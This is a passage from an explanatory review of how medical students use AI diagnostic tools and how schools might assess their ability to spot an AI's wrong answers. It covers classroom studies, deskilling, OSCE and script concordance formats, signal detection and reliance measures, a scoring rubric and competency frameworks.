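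The facilitators rated teamwork from 1 to 5. All four teams without ChatGPT scored 5, while those with it scored 3, 3, 4 and 5. This difference was not statistically significant either, and the facilitators could see which teams had a laptop. More usefully than the scores, their notes describe how students with ChatGPT often turned to the screen and read in silence, and how their teams often accepted its answer without discussing or checking it. These teams were not slower overall, probably because reading replaced talking. If a team has stopped talking, a student who doubts the AI's answer may never say so. This is another reason to have everyone write down a diagnosis before anyone opens the laptop.

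Students in both groups became more confident. The researchers report a larger gain in the group without ChatGPT (P = 0.02), but they ruled out that comparison in their methods section. They also registered the study on the last day of data collection and named no main outcome in advance, so one significant result among many is weak evidence. Four weeks later, the groups did about equally well on a short quiz. By then, the facilitators had discussed every case with every team, which may have evened out any earlier difference in learning.

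*Impact of Clinical Decision Support Systems on Medical Students' Case-Solving Performance* (2025) describes a smaller class in Milan, where 16 students split into three groups that used clinical guidelines, the online reference UpToDate, or ChatGPT-3.5. Each group submitted one joint answer to each of eight questions about an invented patient. Blinded doctors gave the guideline group the highest average score for accuracy (4.0 out of 5), followed by the ChatGPT group (3.7) and the UpToDate group (3.3). Only the difference between the guideline and UpToDate groups was statistically significant, and because there was only one group per tool, one strong student could have produced it.

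When the students had to say which of the patient's values were abnormal, the ChatGPT group answered fastest, in two minutes, but scored only 2.3 for accuracy, compared with 4.3 and 4.0 in the other groups. This was only one question, but students could have checked their answers against the results in front of them.

### What students say helped them judge an AI's answers

Schools could also ask students which parts of their existing course help them find an AI's mistakes. Waldock and colleagues did this during a revision lecture at Imperial College London in January 2024 (*Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful*, 2025). They showed final-year students ten questions from past final exams with GPT-3.5's answers, five of which were wrong. The 148 participants were asked whether each answer was correct and what information they needed to decide.

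On the median question, 61% of students judged the answer correctly. The figure fell to 56% when the researchers counted only those who also gave an accurate reason. Half the answers were wrong, so guessing would have produced about 50%. The physicians in Sakamoto's experiment did about as well as the students, judging the AI's lists correctly 61.5% of the time, though their cases were much harder.

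Waldock and colleagues write that 56% of the students had the knowledge they needed. That overstates what they measured, because 56% is a median across questions, and the students who succeeded could differ from one question to the next.

When the researchers asked which teaching had helped most, 72% of the comments named either pathology or interactive, case-based classes built around questions. Students also drew on outside resources such as question banks. These answers suggest that students catch an AI's errors largely by knowing medicine, which fits Sánchez's argument that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Most of the accurate reasons students gave referred to a specific pathology test, blood marker or symptom.

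The survey can't show that pathology teaching makes students better at the task. The researchers did not compare students who had learned more pathology with those who had learned less, and only 57% of students answered this question. Students may also have named pathology because so many of these questions depended on a laboratory test.

GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and OpenAI had already released a stronger model when the students took the survey. A class that repeated the exercise with a current model would probably have more trouble finding wrong answers. Those answers might also be harder to recognise, so today's students could do worse than 61% even if they knew as much medicine.

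### A year of supervised use

In *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) followed fourth- and fifth-year students at three Chinese medical universities through 12 months of hospital rotations. The students used software that marks abnormalities on scans and a system that suggests diagnoses from the electronic record, always under a senior doctor's supervision. Of the 450 students who started, 372 completed all three questionnaires, given at the start, after six months and after a year.

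In the questionnaires, students rated themselves from 1 to 7 on how actively they took part in AI-assisted diagnosis, how well they understood AI, and how critically they thought about medical problems. All three averages rose, with critical thinking going from 4.23 to 4.78. There was no comparison group without AI, so a year on the wards might have produced the same gain in critical thinking.

Yang and colleagues therefore compared the students with a cross-lagged panel model, which uses each earlier score to predict each later one. Among students who began with the same critical-thinking score, those who reported using AI more went on to report better critical thinking. A student whose reported AI use was one standard deviation above average at the start scored about 0.23 standard deviations higher in critical thinking six months later, other things being equal, or roughly 0.15 points on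 the seven-point scale.

The analysis does more than a survey taken on a single day could. It shows which score came first, and it makes one rival explanation less likely, namely that students who already rated their thinking highly simply used AI more. But several others remain:

- **Something else may raise both scores.** A supervisor who encourages students to question everything could make them more active users of AI and better critical thinkers. So could a student's own conscientiousness. Yang and colleagues adjusted for age, gender and grades, but not for either of these.
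- **Influence may run both ways.** Students who rated their understanding of AI more highly also went on to use it more. A model with influence in both directions fitted the data about as well as the researchers' preferred model, which they kept partly because it was simpler.
- **The questionnaires overlap.** One of the questions about participation asks how far students "critically evaluate AI diagnostic recommendations". One of the critical-thinking statements is about systematically evaluating evidence before reaching a diagnosis. A student who likes to think of themselves as careful will score highly on both.

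The most serious problem for teachers is that none of the three questionnaires tested whether a student could diagnose a patient or reject a wrong answer. In the studies that Tsim and colleagues cite, nearly all first-year students overestimated their performance, so a rise in self-rated critical thinking could partly reflect a rise in confidence.

Yang and colleagues also estimate that students' understanding of AI mediated 38% of the association between using AI and later critical thinking. Their published figures don't support that number. They report an indirect association of 0.142 out of a total of 0.237, which is 60%. Multiplying the two steps in the indirect path (0.341 and 0.289) gives 0.099, or 42% of the total. The claim that AI literacy turns AI use into better thinking is based on this estimate.

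Ong and colleagues repeat the 38% in their editorial, where they compare this study with the trial by Teng and colleagues, in which misleading explanations made students much less accurate. They suggest that supervision may explain why AI appeared helpful in one and harmful in the other. But every student in the Chinese study had a supervisor, so the study can't show what supervision added. The two studies also differed in the students' seniority, the length of exposure and the type of AI. Most importantly, Teng and colleagues scored students' answers, while Yang and colleagues asked students about themselves, so both results could be true of the same students.

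*Dependence on Generative Artificial Intelligence Among Medical Students* reports that over 96% of the students surveyed used generative AI, and that those who depended on it more tended to score lower on critical thinking. The correlation was modest (−0.248), with dependence accounting for only about 6% of the variation in students' critical-thinking rankings. The researchers surveyed students only once, so the correlation may exist because weaker critical thinkers rely on AI more, rather than because AI weakens their thinking.

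This survey doesn't necessarily contradict the Chinese one, because depending on AI is different from actively participating in AI-assisted diagnosis under supervision. A student who compares every suggestion with the scan could score high on participation and low on dependence. Better measures would help to settle whether the surveys conflict. *Association between generative AI dependence and medical students' clinical reasoning*, which also relied on self-reports, recommends adding case studies and OSCE scores.

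### Whether students should learn to reason without AI first

Teachers disagree about what to do while the evidence is this limited. Those who worry about never-skilling want students to reason without AI first. Others think students who will work with AI should learn to handle it early.

Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez (2026), in *When AI Becomes the First Consultant*, argue that students should reason through a case before consulting AI. A student can now type in a patient's symptoms and get a differential diagnosis in seconds, often better organised than the student's own would have been. But that student misses the practice of coming up with possible diagnoses and testing them against the findings. They also point out that doctors in rural areas and poorer countries can't count on a stable internet connection. A student who has only ever reasoned with an AI might be unprepared to work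 there.

Supporters of this view often cite a study of deskilling, the fading of skills that people no longer practise. ICENet's *Deskilling and Automation Bias* (2025), a post on a blog for clinician educators, compares it to atrophy. The study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), looked for deskilling in colonoscopy, where doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At four Polish centres that had started using an AI to highlight possible growths, the researchers examined only the colonoscopies that doctors performed without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these patients before the centres introduced the AI and in 22.4% afterwards.

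A fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients, but the study was observational. Like Hayden's exercise, it compared results before and after, so a change in something else, such as the patients or the doctors' workload, could explain the fall. The doctors were also experienced, and the skill was spotting a growth on a screen. The results suggest that people may lose a skill when they rely on AI, but can't show whether students who use AI from the start will fail to learn to diagnose. Those students might do worse than the doctors because they have no earlier skill to fall back on, or better if a teacher makes sure they still practise.

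One reason to expose medical students to AI early is that many already use it. Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez cite an Austrian survey in which 80% of 438 students had used AI for their studies. If a school keeps AI out of its classes, students may therefore just use it without guidance. The Yale researchers add that shielding students from technology they will almost certainly meet in practice may be poor teaching. According to Virginia Tech Carilion School of Medicine's summary of an article in *BMJ Evidence-Based Medicine*, generic warnings do not prevent automation bias, and training should include practice in questioning AI outputs.

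Early exposure has also produced some encouraging results, but they are easy to overrate. The weakest students gained most in Hayden's exercise, but nobody tested them afterwards on a new case without the chatbot, so they may have done better only because they had its help. Reviews of AI-based teaching are also inconclusive. Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez describe a meta-analysis which found that such teaching may improve healthcare students' critical thinking and clinical reasoning, but the certainty of the evidence was rated very low. Another review found null, mixed and negative results, particularly when students used AI without structured guidance.

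Part of the disagreement comes from treating two proposals as one. A school can ask students to reason before consulting AI in each case, or it can keep AI away from them for the first months or years of the degree. The first proposal, the commit-first rule, has some support from Xu's experiments with skin photographs. It takes a few minutes and is compatible with using AI from the first year. Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez themselves recommend that students justify a differential diagnosis before asking an AI for feedback and alternatives.

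The second proposal rests mainly on theory. Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez acknowledge that the studies they cite are not direct evidence that AI harms students' reasoning. To test whether it does, schools could randomly assign students to go without AI for a year, to use it only after recording their own diagnosis, or to use it freely. At the end, all the students would diagnose new patients without AI, then judge a mixture of right and wrong AI answers. If the students who went without AI did better on the first test but worse on the second, both sides would have been partly right.

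Until someone does this, the first proposal looks like the better default for most classes. A delay makes more sense for a particular skill that students have barely begun to learn. A student who has never taken a history of chest pain has little to compare with an AI's account of such a history.

### What schools require

Existing requirements mostly protect students' ability to do the work themselves. The Association of American Medical Colleges lists 13 core activities that students should be able to perform when they start residency, including documenting a consultation. It drew up the list in 2014, long before students could get an AI to write the note. Yale's first-year students must submit a note to pass their OSCE, although its quality doesn't affect their score.

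Rules on AI use vary with the stage of training. The University of British Columbia does not let its students use AI on real patient cases. The Virginia Tech Carilion educator describes a rule that residents must pass a review before an AI can write their notes.

A student could meet all these requirements without ever finding a mistake in an AI's diagnosis. The residents' review comes closest to making AI use depend on demonstrated skill, but the skill is writing a note, and a resident who writes good notes may still overlook an error in an AI-written one.

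## What to assess and how to score it

A school has to decide what would count as evidence that a student can catch an AI's mistake. Questioning an AI's reasoning takes several abilities, and a student may have some without the others. For example, a student might diagnose well alone but defer to an AI that gives a different diagnosis, or reject a wrong answer but be unable to explain the decision to the patient.

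| What to assess | What the student does | Suitable instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis without AI | Writes a ranked differential diagnosis and the findings behind it | Recorded case or OSCE station with no AI |
| Detection of a wrong answer | Rejects a planted wrong diagnosis | Recorded cases |
| Acceptance of a right answer | Gives up a wrong diagnosis for the AI's right one | Recorded cases |
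| Quality of the reason | Names a finding and says how it bears on the rival diagnoses | Written answers in recorded cases; script concordance test |
| Evidence sought | Examines the patient, opens the record or orders a test that could separate the diagnoses | OSCE station |
| Confidence calibration | States a percentage confidence before and after seeing the AI's answer | Recorded cases |
| Final decision, documentation and explanation | Acts on the diagnosis, notes the AI's advice and the reasons for following it or not, and tells the patient | OSCE station with an actor; workplace observation |

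A recorded case runs on a computer that logs each answer the student gives and each page they open. It suits abilities that take many answers to measure, because a student can finish 20 six-minute cases in two hours.

### What each format can measure

An OSCE station for undergraduates usually lasts seven to ten minutes, according to *Ten tips for utilizing AI to generate high quality OSCE stations* (2026), and examiners score it with a checklist, an overall rating or both. In a ten-minute station based on the Lahore case, the student could spend five minutes with the patient, write a diagnosis, read the AI's answer, and go back to the patient. The examiner would record whether and when the student checked the eyelids. Near the end, the actor could ask, "The nurse said the computer thinks it's ALS. Is it?" The checklist for the reply might include naming both possibilities, giving the evidence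 for each, and explaining what happens next.

*The Validity of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Medical Students* describes the OSCE as one of the most widely accepted assessment tools in medical education. It became accepted through ordinary stations on communication, physical examination and reasoning, but no published station for scrutinising an AI's diagnosis appears to have been validated.

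A script concordance test measures how students weigh a finding. Each item gives a short case, a proposed diagnosis and a new piece of information, and the student rates from −2 to +2 how much less or more likely the information makes the diagnosis. An item might propose ALS and then add that the patient's eyelids droop by evening. In *Pain Management in Older Adults*, 13 geriatricians answered every item, and the distribution of their answers became the scoring key. Under the usual method, the experts' most popular answer earns one point, and other answers earn partial credit in proportion to how many experts chose them. If eight of the 13 chose −2, four chose −1 and one chose 0, those answers would earn 1, 0.5 and 0.125 points.

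This format has better evidence than the others, though the evidence is about clinical reasoning in general. *A digital recipe for enhancing clinical reasoning* cites a series of studies that support its reliability and construct validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to). The format can also collect many answers quickly. Kojich, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating clinical reasoning in first year DPT students*, wrote 30 cases with three questions each for physical therapy students.

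The score measures agreement with a panel, and the panel can be wrong. If the panelists defer to AI, students will earn points for deferring too, so the panelists should answer without knowing that an AI proposed the diagnosis. The test also tells the student about the eyelid finding, so it can't show whether the student would have looked for it.

Using LLMs as the expert panel would make the problem worse. In *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners*, 25 second-year medical students took a test written by ChatGPT-4o, with six LLMs standing in for the experts. This saves time, but a test of scrutiny scored this way would reward students for agreeing with the kind of system they are supposed to question. *Artificial Intelligence in Script Concordance Test Development* recommends that human experts still check the items and set the reference scores. Teachers who want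 ready-made practice items could look at the 750 public questions described in *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, though students could find them before an examination.

For the workplace, Heslin proposes forms on which supervisors record how a learner responds to an AI's recommendation, along with case discussions and written reflections in a portfolio, but has not evaluated any of these. A supervisor can see whether a student checks the AI's facts and explains the decision well. But the supervisor often won't know for days whether the AI was wrong, and a good AI may make no mistakes during the observation, so supervisors can't calculate a detection rate from workplace observation.

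### Counting right and wrong rejections

With recorded cases, the teacher knows which answers are wrong and can calculate two rates. The error detection rate, H, is the proportion of the AI's wrong answers that the student rejects. The false rejection rate, F, is the proportion of the AI's right answers that the student rejects. A student who rejects every answer has a perfect H, so H is not very informative without F.

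Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, combines the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who have to spot an AI's inaccurate or unfair outputs. The measure of discrimination is

d' = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A student who rejects right and wrong answers equally often has a d' of 0, and a higher d' means that the student tells them apart better.

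Suppose two students each work through 20 cases, and the AI is wrong in six.

| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (H) | 5 of 6 (83%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Right answers rejected (F) | 7 of 14 (50%) | 1 of 14 (7%) |
| z(H) | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| z(F) | 0.00 | −1.47 |
| d' | 0.97 | 1.90 |
| AI answers handled correctly | 12 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

Student B catches one fewer error but judges the AI's answers better, so a teacher who counted only the errors caught would rank the students in the wrong order.

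The gap would widen on a ward where the AI was wrong only 10% of the time. In 1,000 cases at these rates, A would catch 83 of the 100 errors but also reject 450 right answers, while B would catch 67 and reject 64. Whether A's 16 or 17 extra catches are worth almost 400 needless rejections depends on what a rejection involves, because looking at the eyelids again takes a minute but withholding a treatment could do far more harm.

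That depends on how readily a student should reject, and d' excludes readiness to reject by design. Signal detection theory measures it separately, as response bias: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2. A negative value means the student leans towards rejecting. Student A scores −0.48 and student B scores 0.52. The two measures lead to different feedback. A student with a low d' needs to learn what separates right answers from wrong ones, while a student with a good d' and an extreme c mainly needs to adjust how much evidence they demand.

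### What six errors leave uncertain

Six wrong AI answers are too few to measure a student precisely. If B had caught one more error or one fewer, d' would have been 2.43 or 1.47 instead of 1.90. A student who catches two-thirds of errors in the long run will catch five or six out of six about 35% of the time, and three or fewer about 32% of the time.

The formula also fails for a student who caught all six, because z(100%) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), an experiment outside medicine on telling AI from people online, used a common correction that adds 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of cases before dividing. The correction pulls extreme scores towards the middle, as the last row of this table shows. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Those for H and F use the Wilson method, which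 works fairly well with small numbers.

| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| H | 83% (44% to 97%) | 67% (30% to 90%) |
| F | 50% (27% to 73%) | 7% (1% to 31%) |
| Corrected d' | 0.79 (−0.5 to 2.1) | 1.65 (0.3 to 3.0) |

The intervals for d' are approximate with so few cases. The students' d' values differ by 0.86, with an interval from about −1.0 to 2.7, so the session can't establish that B discriminates better. It gives stronger evidence that the students differ in false rejections, because a gap as large as seven against one would arise only about 3% of the time if they were equally prone to them.

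A teacher would need about 85 wrong AI answers to estimate B's detection rate to within ten percentage points. Twenty cases are therefore enough for feedback but not for failing a student on d'. A school can learn more from them about a whole class, since 100 students would make 600 decisions about wrong answers. But if every student saw the same six errors, the result would depend heavily on which six the teacher chose.

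### Comparing answers before and after the AI

H and F also don't distinguish reliance from agreement. If a student diagnoses myasthenia and the AI then correctly says the same, the student is counted as accepting a right answer without having relied on the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when a person's first answer matches the advice. Researchers therefore record the person's answer before showing the AI's, and look at the cases where the two differ.

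Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 of them used this two-step procedure. Ten scored reliance with a pair of measures:

- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** covers cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the proportion in which the person kept the right answer.
- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** covers cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the proportion in which the person switched to the right answer.

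The indices in the Swedish ear study convert to an RSR of about 42% and an RAIR of about 48% for students. Most evidence on these measures comes from outside medicine, since 20 of the 22 studies used lay people.

Student B's 20 cases might have gone like this:

| First answers | Cases | What B did next |
|---|---|---|
| B right, AI wrong | 3 | Kept the right answer twice, gave it up once |
| Both wrong, different diagnoses | 2 | Kept their own wrong answer both times |
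| Both wrong, same diagnosis | 1 | Kept the shared answer |
| B wrong, AI right | 5 | Switched to the right answer four times, kept the wrong one once |
| Both right | 9 | Kept the right answer |

B's RSR is 2 out of 3 and RAIR is 4 out of 5. B diagnosed 12 cases correctly alone and 15 with the AI. B's performance also looks less impressive in the table than it did from the d' of 1.90 alone, because two of B's four rejections of wrong answers ended in another wrong diagnosis, and B rejected 20% of the right answers that would have required a change of mind, compared with 7% of right answers overall. Estimates from these smaller groups of cases are even less certain, so a teacher should report the counts with the percentages.

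Both measures are necessary because one can improve while the other gets worse. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with feature-based explanations, but people who saw examples had a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation. A single score can hide this. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and showed no sign of getting better at telling right advice from wrong.

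Teachers should record students' confidence separately. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measured self-assessment as the number of answers people thought they had right minus the number they actually got right. A student who expected 17 right answers and got 15 would have an error of +2. A student can estimate the total correctly and still be confident about the cases they got wrong, so teachers should also collect a confidence percentage for each case and compare the average for right answers with the average for wrong ones.

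### A rubric for the reason

A student can reject a wrong AI answer by luck. Student A rejected 12 of the AI's 20 answers, and someone who rejected answers at random 60% of the time would have a 23% chance of catching at least five of the six errors. To separate luck from judgement, a teacher can score the student's written reason separately from the decision, both when the AI is right and when it is wrong. This draft scoring guide uses the patient with myasthenia, and no one has tested it on students.

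| Points | The student's reason | Example when the AI wrongly says ALS | Example when the AI rightly says myasthenia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives none, or only a view about AI in general | "AI makes things up." | "AI is usually right." |
| 1 | Makes a claim about the case that is false or doesn't separate the diagnoses | "ALS is too rare." | "She's weak." |
| 2 | Names a true finding, or a gap in the record, that bears on the AI's answer | "There's no electromyogram in the record." | "She has the antibodies." |
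| 3 | Also compares the main rival diagnosis and proposes a useful check | "ALS spares the eyelids, but hers droop. I'd see if they sink when she looks up." | "ALS wouldn't explain the antibodies or the eyelids. I'd see if ice lifts them." |

When the AI is wrong, a rejection that scores 0 or 1 counts as lucky, and one that scores 2 or 3 counts as reasoned. "ALS is too rare" scores 1 because myasthenia is rare too. Pointing out the missing electromyogram scores 2 because it discredits the AI's evidence but doesn't show which disease the woman has. If two of A's five successful rejections were reasoned and three of B's four were, B would score higher than A on reasoned detection as well as on d'.

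Students, like LLMs, can make up a good reason after deciding. A time-stamped record of their actions helps detect this. If a student cites the eyelids but never examined them or opened that page, the reason probably didn't lead to the decision. Before using the rubric for marks, two teachers should score the same answers independently and check how often they agree.

### What can make a score misleading

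Asking students to rate themselves is the easiest way to assess them, but it can't replace measuring a detection rate, because students often overestimate their performance. In Ma, Song and colleagues' review *Promoting AI Competencies for Medical Students* (2024), six of 11 AI courses measured knowledge before and after teaching, five with self-ratings and only one with an objective test. Self-ratings may still show whether students liked a course or feel ready to use AI.

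If students gain marks for catching the AI's errors but lose none for rejecting its sound answers, they can score best by rejecting everything. Giving equal weight to the share of errors they catch (H) and the share of sound answers they accept (1 − F) removes that advantage, because a student who always rejects and one who always accepts both average 50%. Examiners should also give credit for accepting a sound answer for a good reason, so that students don't feel they must find fault to pass.

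Students may also learn to recognise the station and distrust the laptop if the only station with one is the one with a planted error. A school could put an AI's answer in several stations and make it wrong in one or two, chosen afresh each year. That requires many versions of each case, which LLMs do not yet make easy to produce. In *Large language model-generated versus teacher-written objective structured clinical examination stations*, teachers judged only one of five stations written by GPT-4o ready to use, compared with all five written by teachers. The main faults were inaccuracies and marking grids that didn't match the learning objectives, either of which could give students an unplanned error. GPT-4o is an old model, so a current one might do better, but each station would still need checking.

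Success in one case only weakly predicts success in the next, a problem medical educators call case specificity. Catching a false ALS diagnosis shows some knowledge of neurology but may show little about how a student would handle an AI's wrong answer in a child with a fever. The type of error also matters, as the Berlin experiments showed. An assessment with six errors should therefore draw them from different parts of medicine and include invented facts, wrong inferences and omissions. This makes the total score more representative but leaves only one or two errors of each type, so the teacher can't say much about any single weakness.

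Finally, a student who misses an error may not know the medicine. The unaided answer gives some indication, because a student who wrote "myasthenia" and then changed to ALS had at least thought of the right disease. After the case, the teacher can also ask which of the two diseases usually causes drooping eyelids. A student who answers wrongly needs to learn some neurology, while one who answers correctly but accepted ALS anyway needs practice in using that knowledge to question an AI's diagnosis. Alternatively, the teacher can give everyone a one-page summary of both diseases during the case, so that the score depends less on memory.

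### What competency lists require

Schools could look to published lists of AI competencies for guidance on standards. These lists are in demand, as the proportion of medical schools in the United States and Canada that include AI in the curriculum rose from 53% in 2023 to 77% in 2024, according to AAMC's *Artificial Intelligence Competencies Across the Learning Continuum*. *AI Competency* divides setting standards into four steps: listing competencies, designing training, choosing assessments and deciding pass levels. It finds that much of the discussion has been limited to the first step.

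Gong and colleagues make the clearest case for assessing demonstrated performance. Their consensus list for medical students has 21 indicators, eight for knowledge, eight for skills and five for attitudes. They propose written tests for knowledge, OSCEs with AI scenarios for skills, and situational judgement tests for attitudes, and they recommend repeating the assessment from admission through clinical training. A school would still have to write the OSCE stations and show that they work.

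The other proposals, listed from newest to oldest, mostly describe what people should learn. *What the AI era doctor should know* (Hunt, Sprehe and colleagues, May 2026) reviews research up to July 2025 on competencies proposed for medical students, and describes the recommendations as fragmented.

*A Competency Framework for Medical AI Education* (Cai et al., 2026) presents a framework for medical professionals with six dimensions and four levels, based partly on interviews or comments from 24 experts. It also turns the framework into five training modules, each with an assessment. However, the reported results of the pilot workshop were satisfaction (4.00 on average), engagement and self-reported confidence (3.63), none of which shows whether participants could catch an error. The study includes explaining AI-supported recommendations to patients among the needs of clinical practice, and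 an OSCE station with an actor playing the patient could test that skill directly.

*What and When* sets out seven competencies and 37 learning objectives for medical students, and covers LLMs. One objective is to adapt to new AI technologies while "critically assessing their relevance and impact on clinical practice and patient outcomes". An examiner can't score that until someone translates it into specific behaviour, such as rejecting an unfamiliar tool's wrong answer and giving the finding that contradicts it. The preprint of *What and When* describes a four-round process between May 2024 and January 2025, with a panel that included 14 students and two professors. In the fourth round, an external panel of experts proposed one competency and two objectives. Even with agreement on what students should learn, examiners still need to decide how well students must do it to pass.

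*The Digital Health Competencies in Medical Education Framework* (2025) covers all of digital health, so AI is only part of its subject. Çalışkan, Demir and Karaca (2022), in *Artificial intelligence in medical education curriculum*, surveyed experts in 2020, before students could ask a public chatbot for a differential diagnosis. A school using their list today would have to add the ability to scrutinize an AI's written explanations.

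*Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, reports recommendations that schools train students to detect errors. In Ma and colleagues' review of earlier courses and proposals, seven of the 18 proposals included evaluating AI tools, but only one of the 11 actual courses explicitly taught students to evaluate AI models critically.

### Whether to examine the student alone, with AI, or both

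One argument for assessing students without an AI is that they need medical knowledge to question its reasoning, and that it may be unavailable or wrong. There is also some evidence that unaided skill carries over to work with an AI. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions by doctors and lay people from ten datasets, including diagnoses of skin cancer and searches for lesions during colonoscopy. In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without an AI, those who were more accurate without it were also more accurate with it. Part of that link is unsurprising, because people judged the same cases both times, and those who already knew an answer had little need of advice.

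An examination with AI resembles the work that students will do, and it can reveal a failure that an unaided test would miss. When people in the ten datasets disagreed with the AI, they rejected its answer 80% of the time when it was wrong (H) and 66% of the time when it was right (F), which gives a d' of only about 0.43. They were mostly reluctant to change their minds, whether or not the AI was right. Berger and colleagues also found no systematic difference between strong and weak performers in how they took advice, so a high unaided score doesn't guarantee good use of an AI.

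But a student who contributes nothing can still score well on accuracy with AI. In the worked example, a student who copied every AI answer would be right in 14 of the 20 cases, only one fewer than B. If the AI were right in 19 of 20, that student would probably outscore the rest of the class. An examination with AI therefore has to score H, F and the reasons as well as the final diagnosis.

The way hospitals use AI could also change which skill matters more. Berger and colleagues tested an arrangement in which a person and an AI answer independently. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. This was 4.45 percentage points more accurate on average than giving people the AI's advice, though 22–49% of cases needed the second person, who rejected wrong AI answers only 47% of the time. In a hospital that worked this way, doctors would mainly need to diagnose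 well without AI, so the argument for examining them without it would be stronger.

For now, students need both examinations, because each provides information that the other doesn't. A student who does well alone but badly with AI needs practice with an AI that is sometimes wrong. A student who does badly in both needs to learn more medicine first. A student who does badly alone but well with AI may have learned to check carefully or may be copying the AI. The written reasons and the RSR should help show which.

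The easiest way to get both results is to mark the answer that students commit to before they see the AI's. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) gives another reason to collect this first answer. Researchers can use it to compare the final decisions with the best that anyone could have achieved by combining the person's answers with the AI's. But students who know that help is coming may put little effort into a first answer, particularly if only the last one counts. A school can give marks for both answers, or set a separate group of cases with no AI. It should also require a pass in the unaided part, so that students who can't diagnose without an AI can't pass by relying on a good one.
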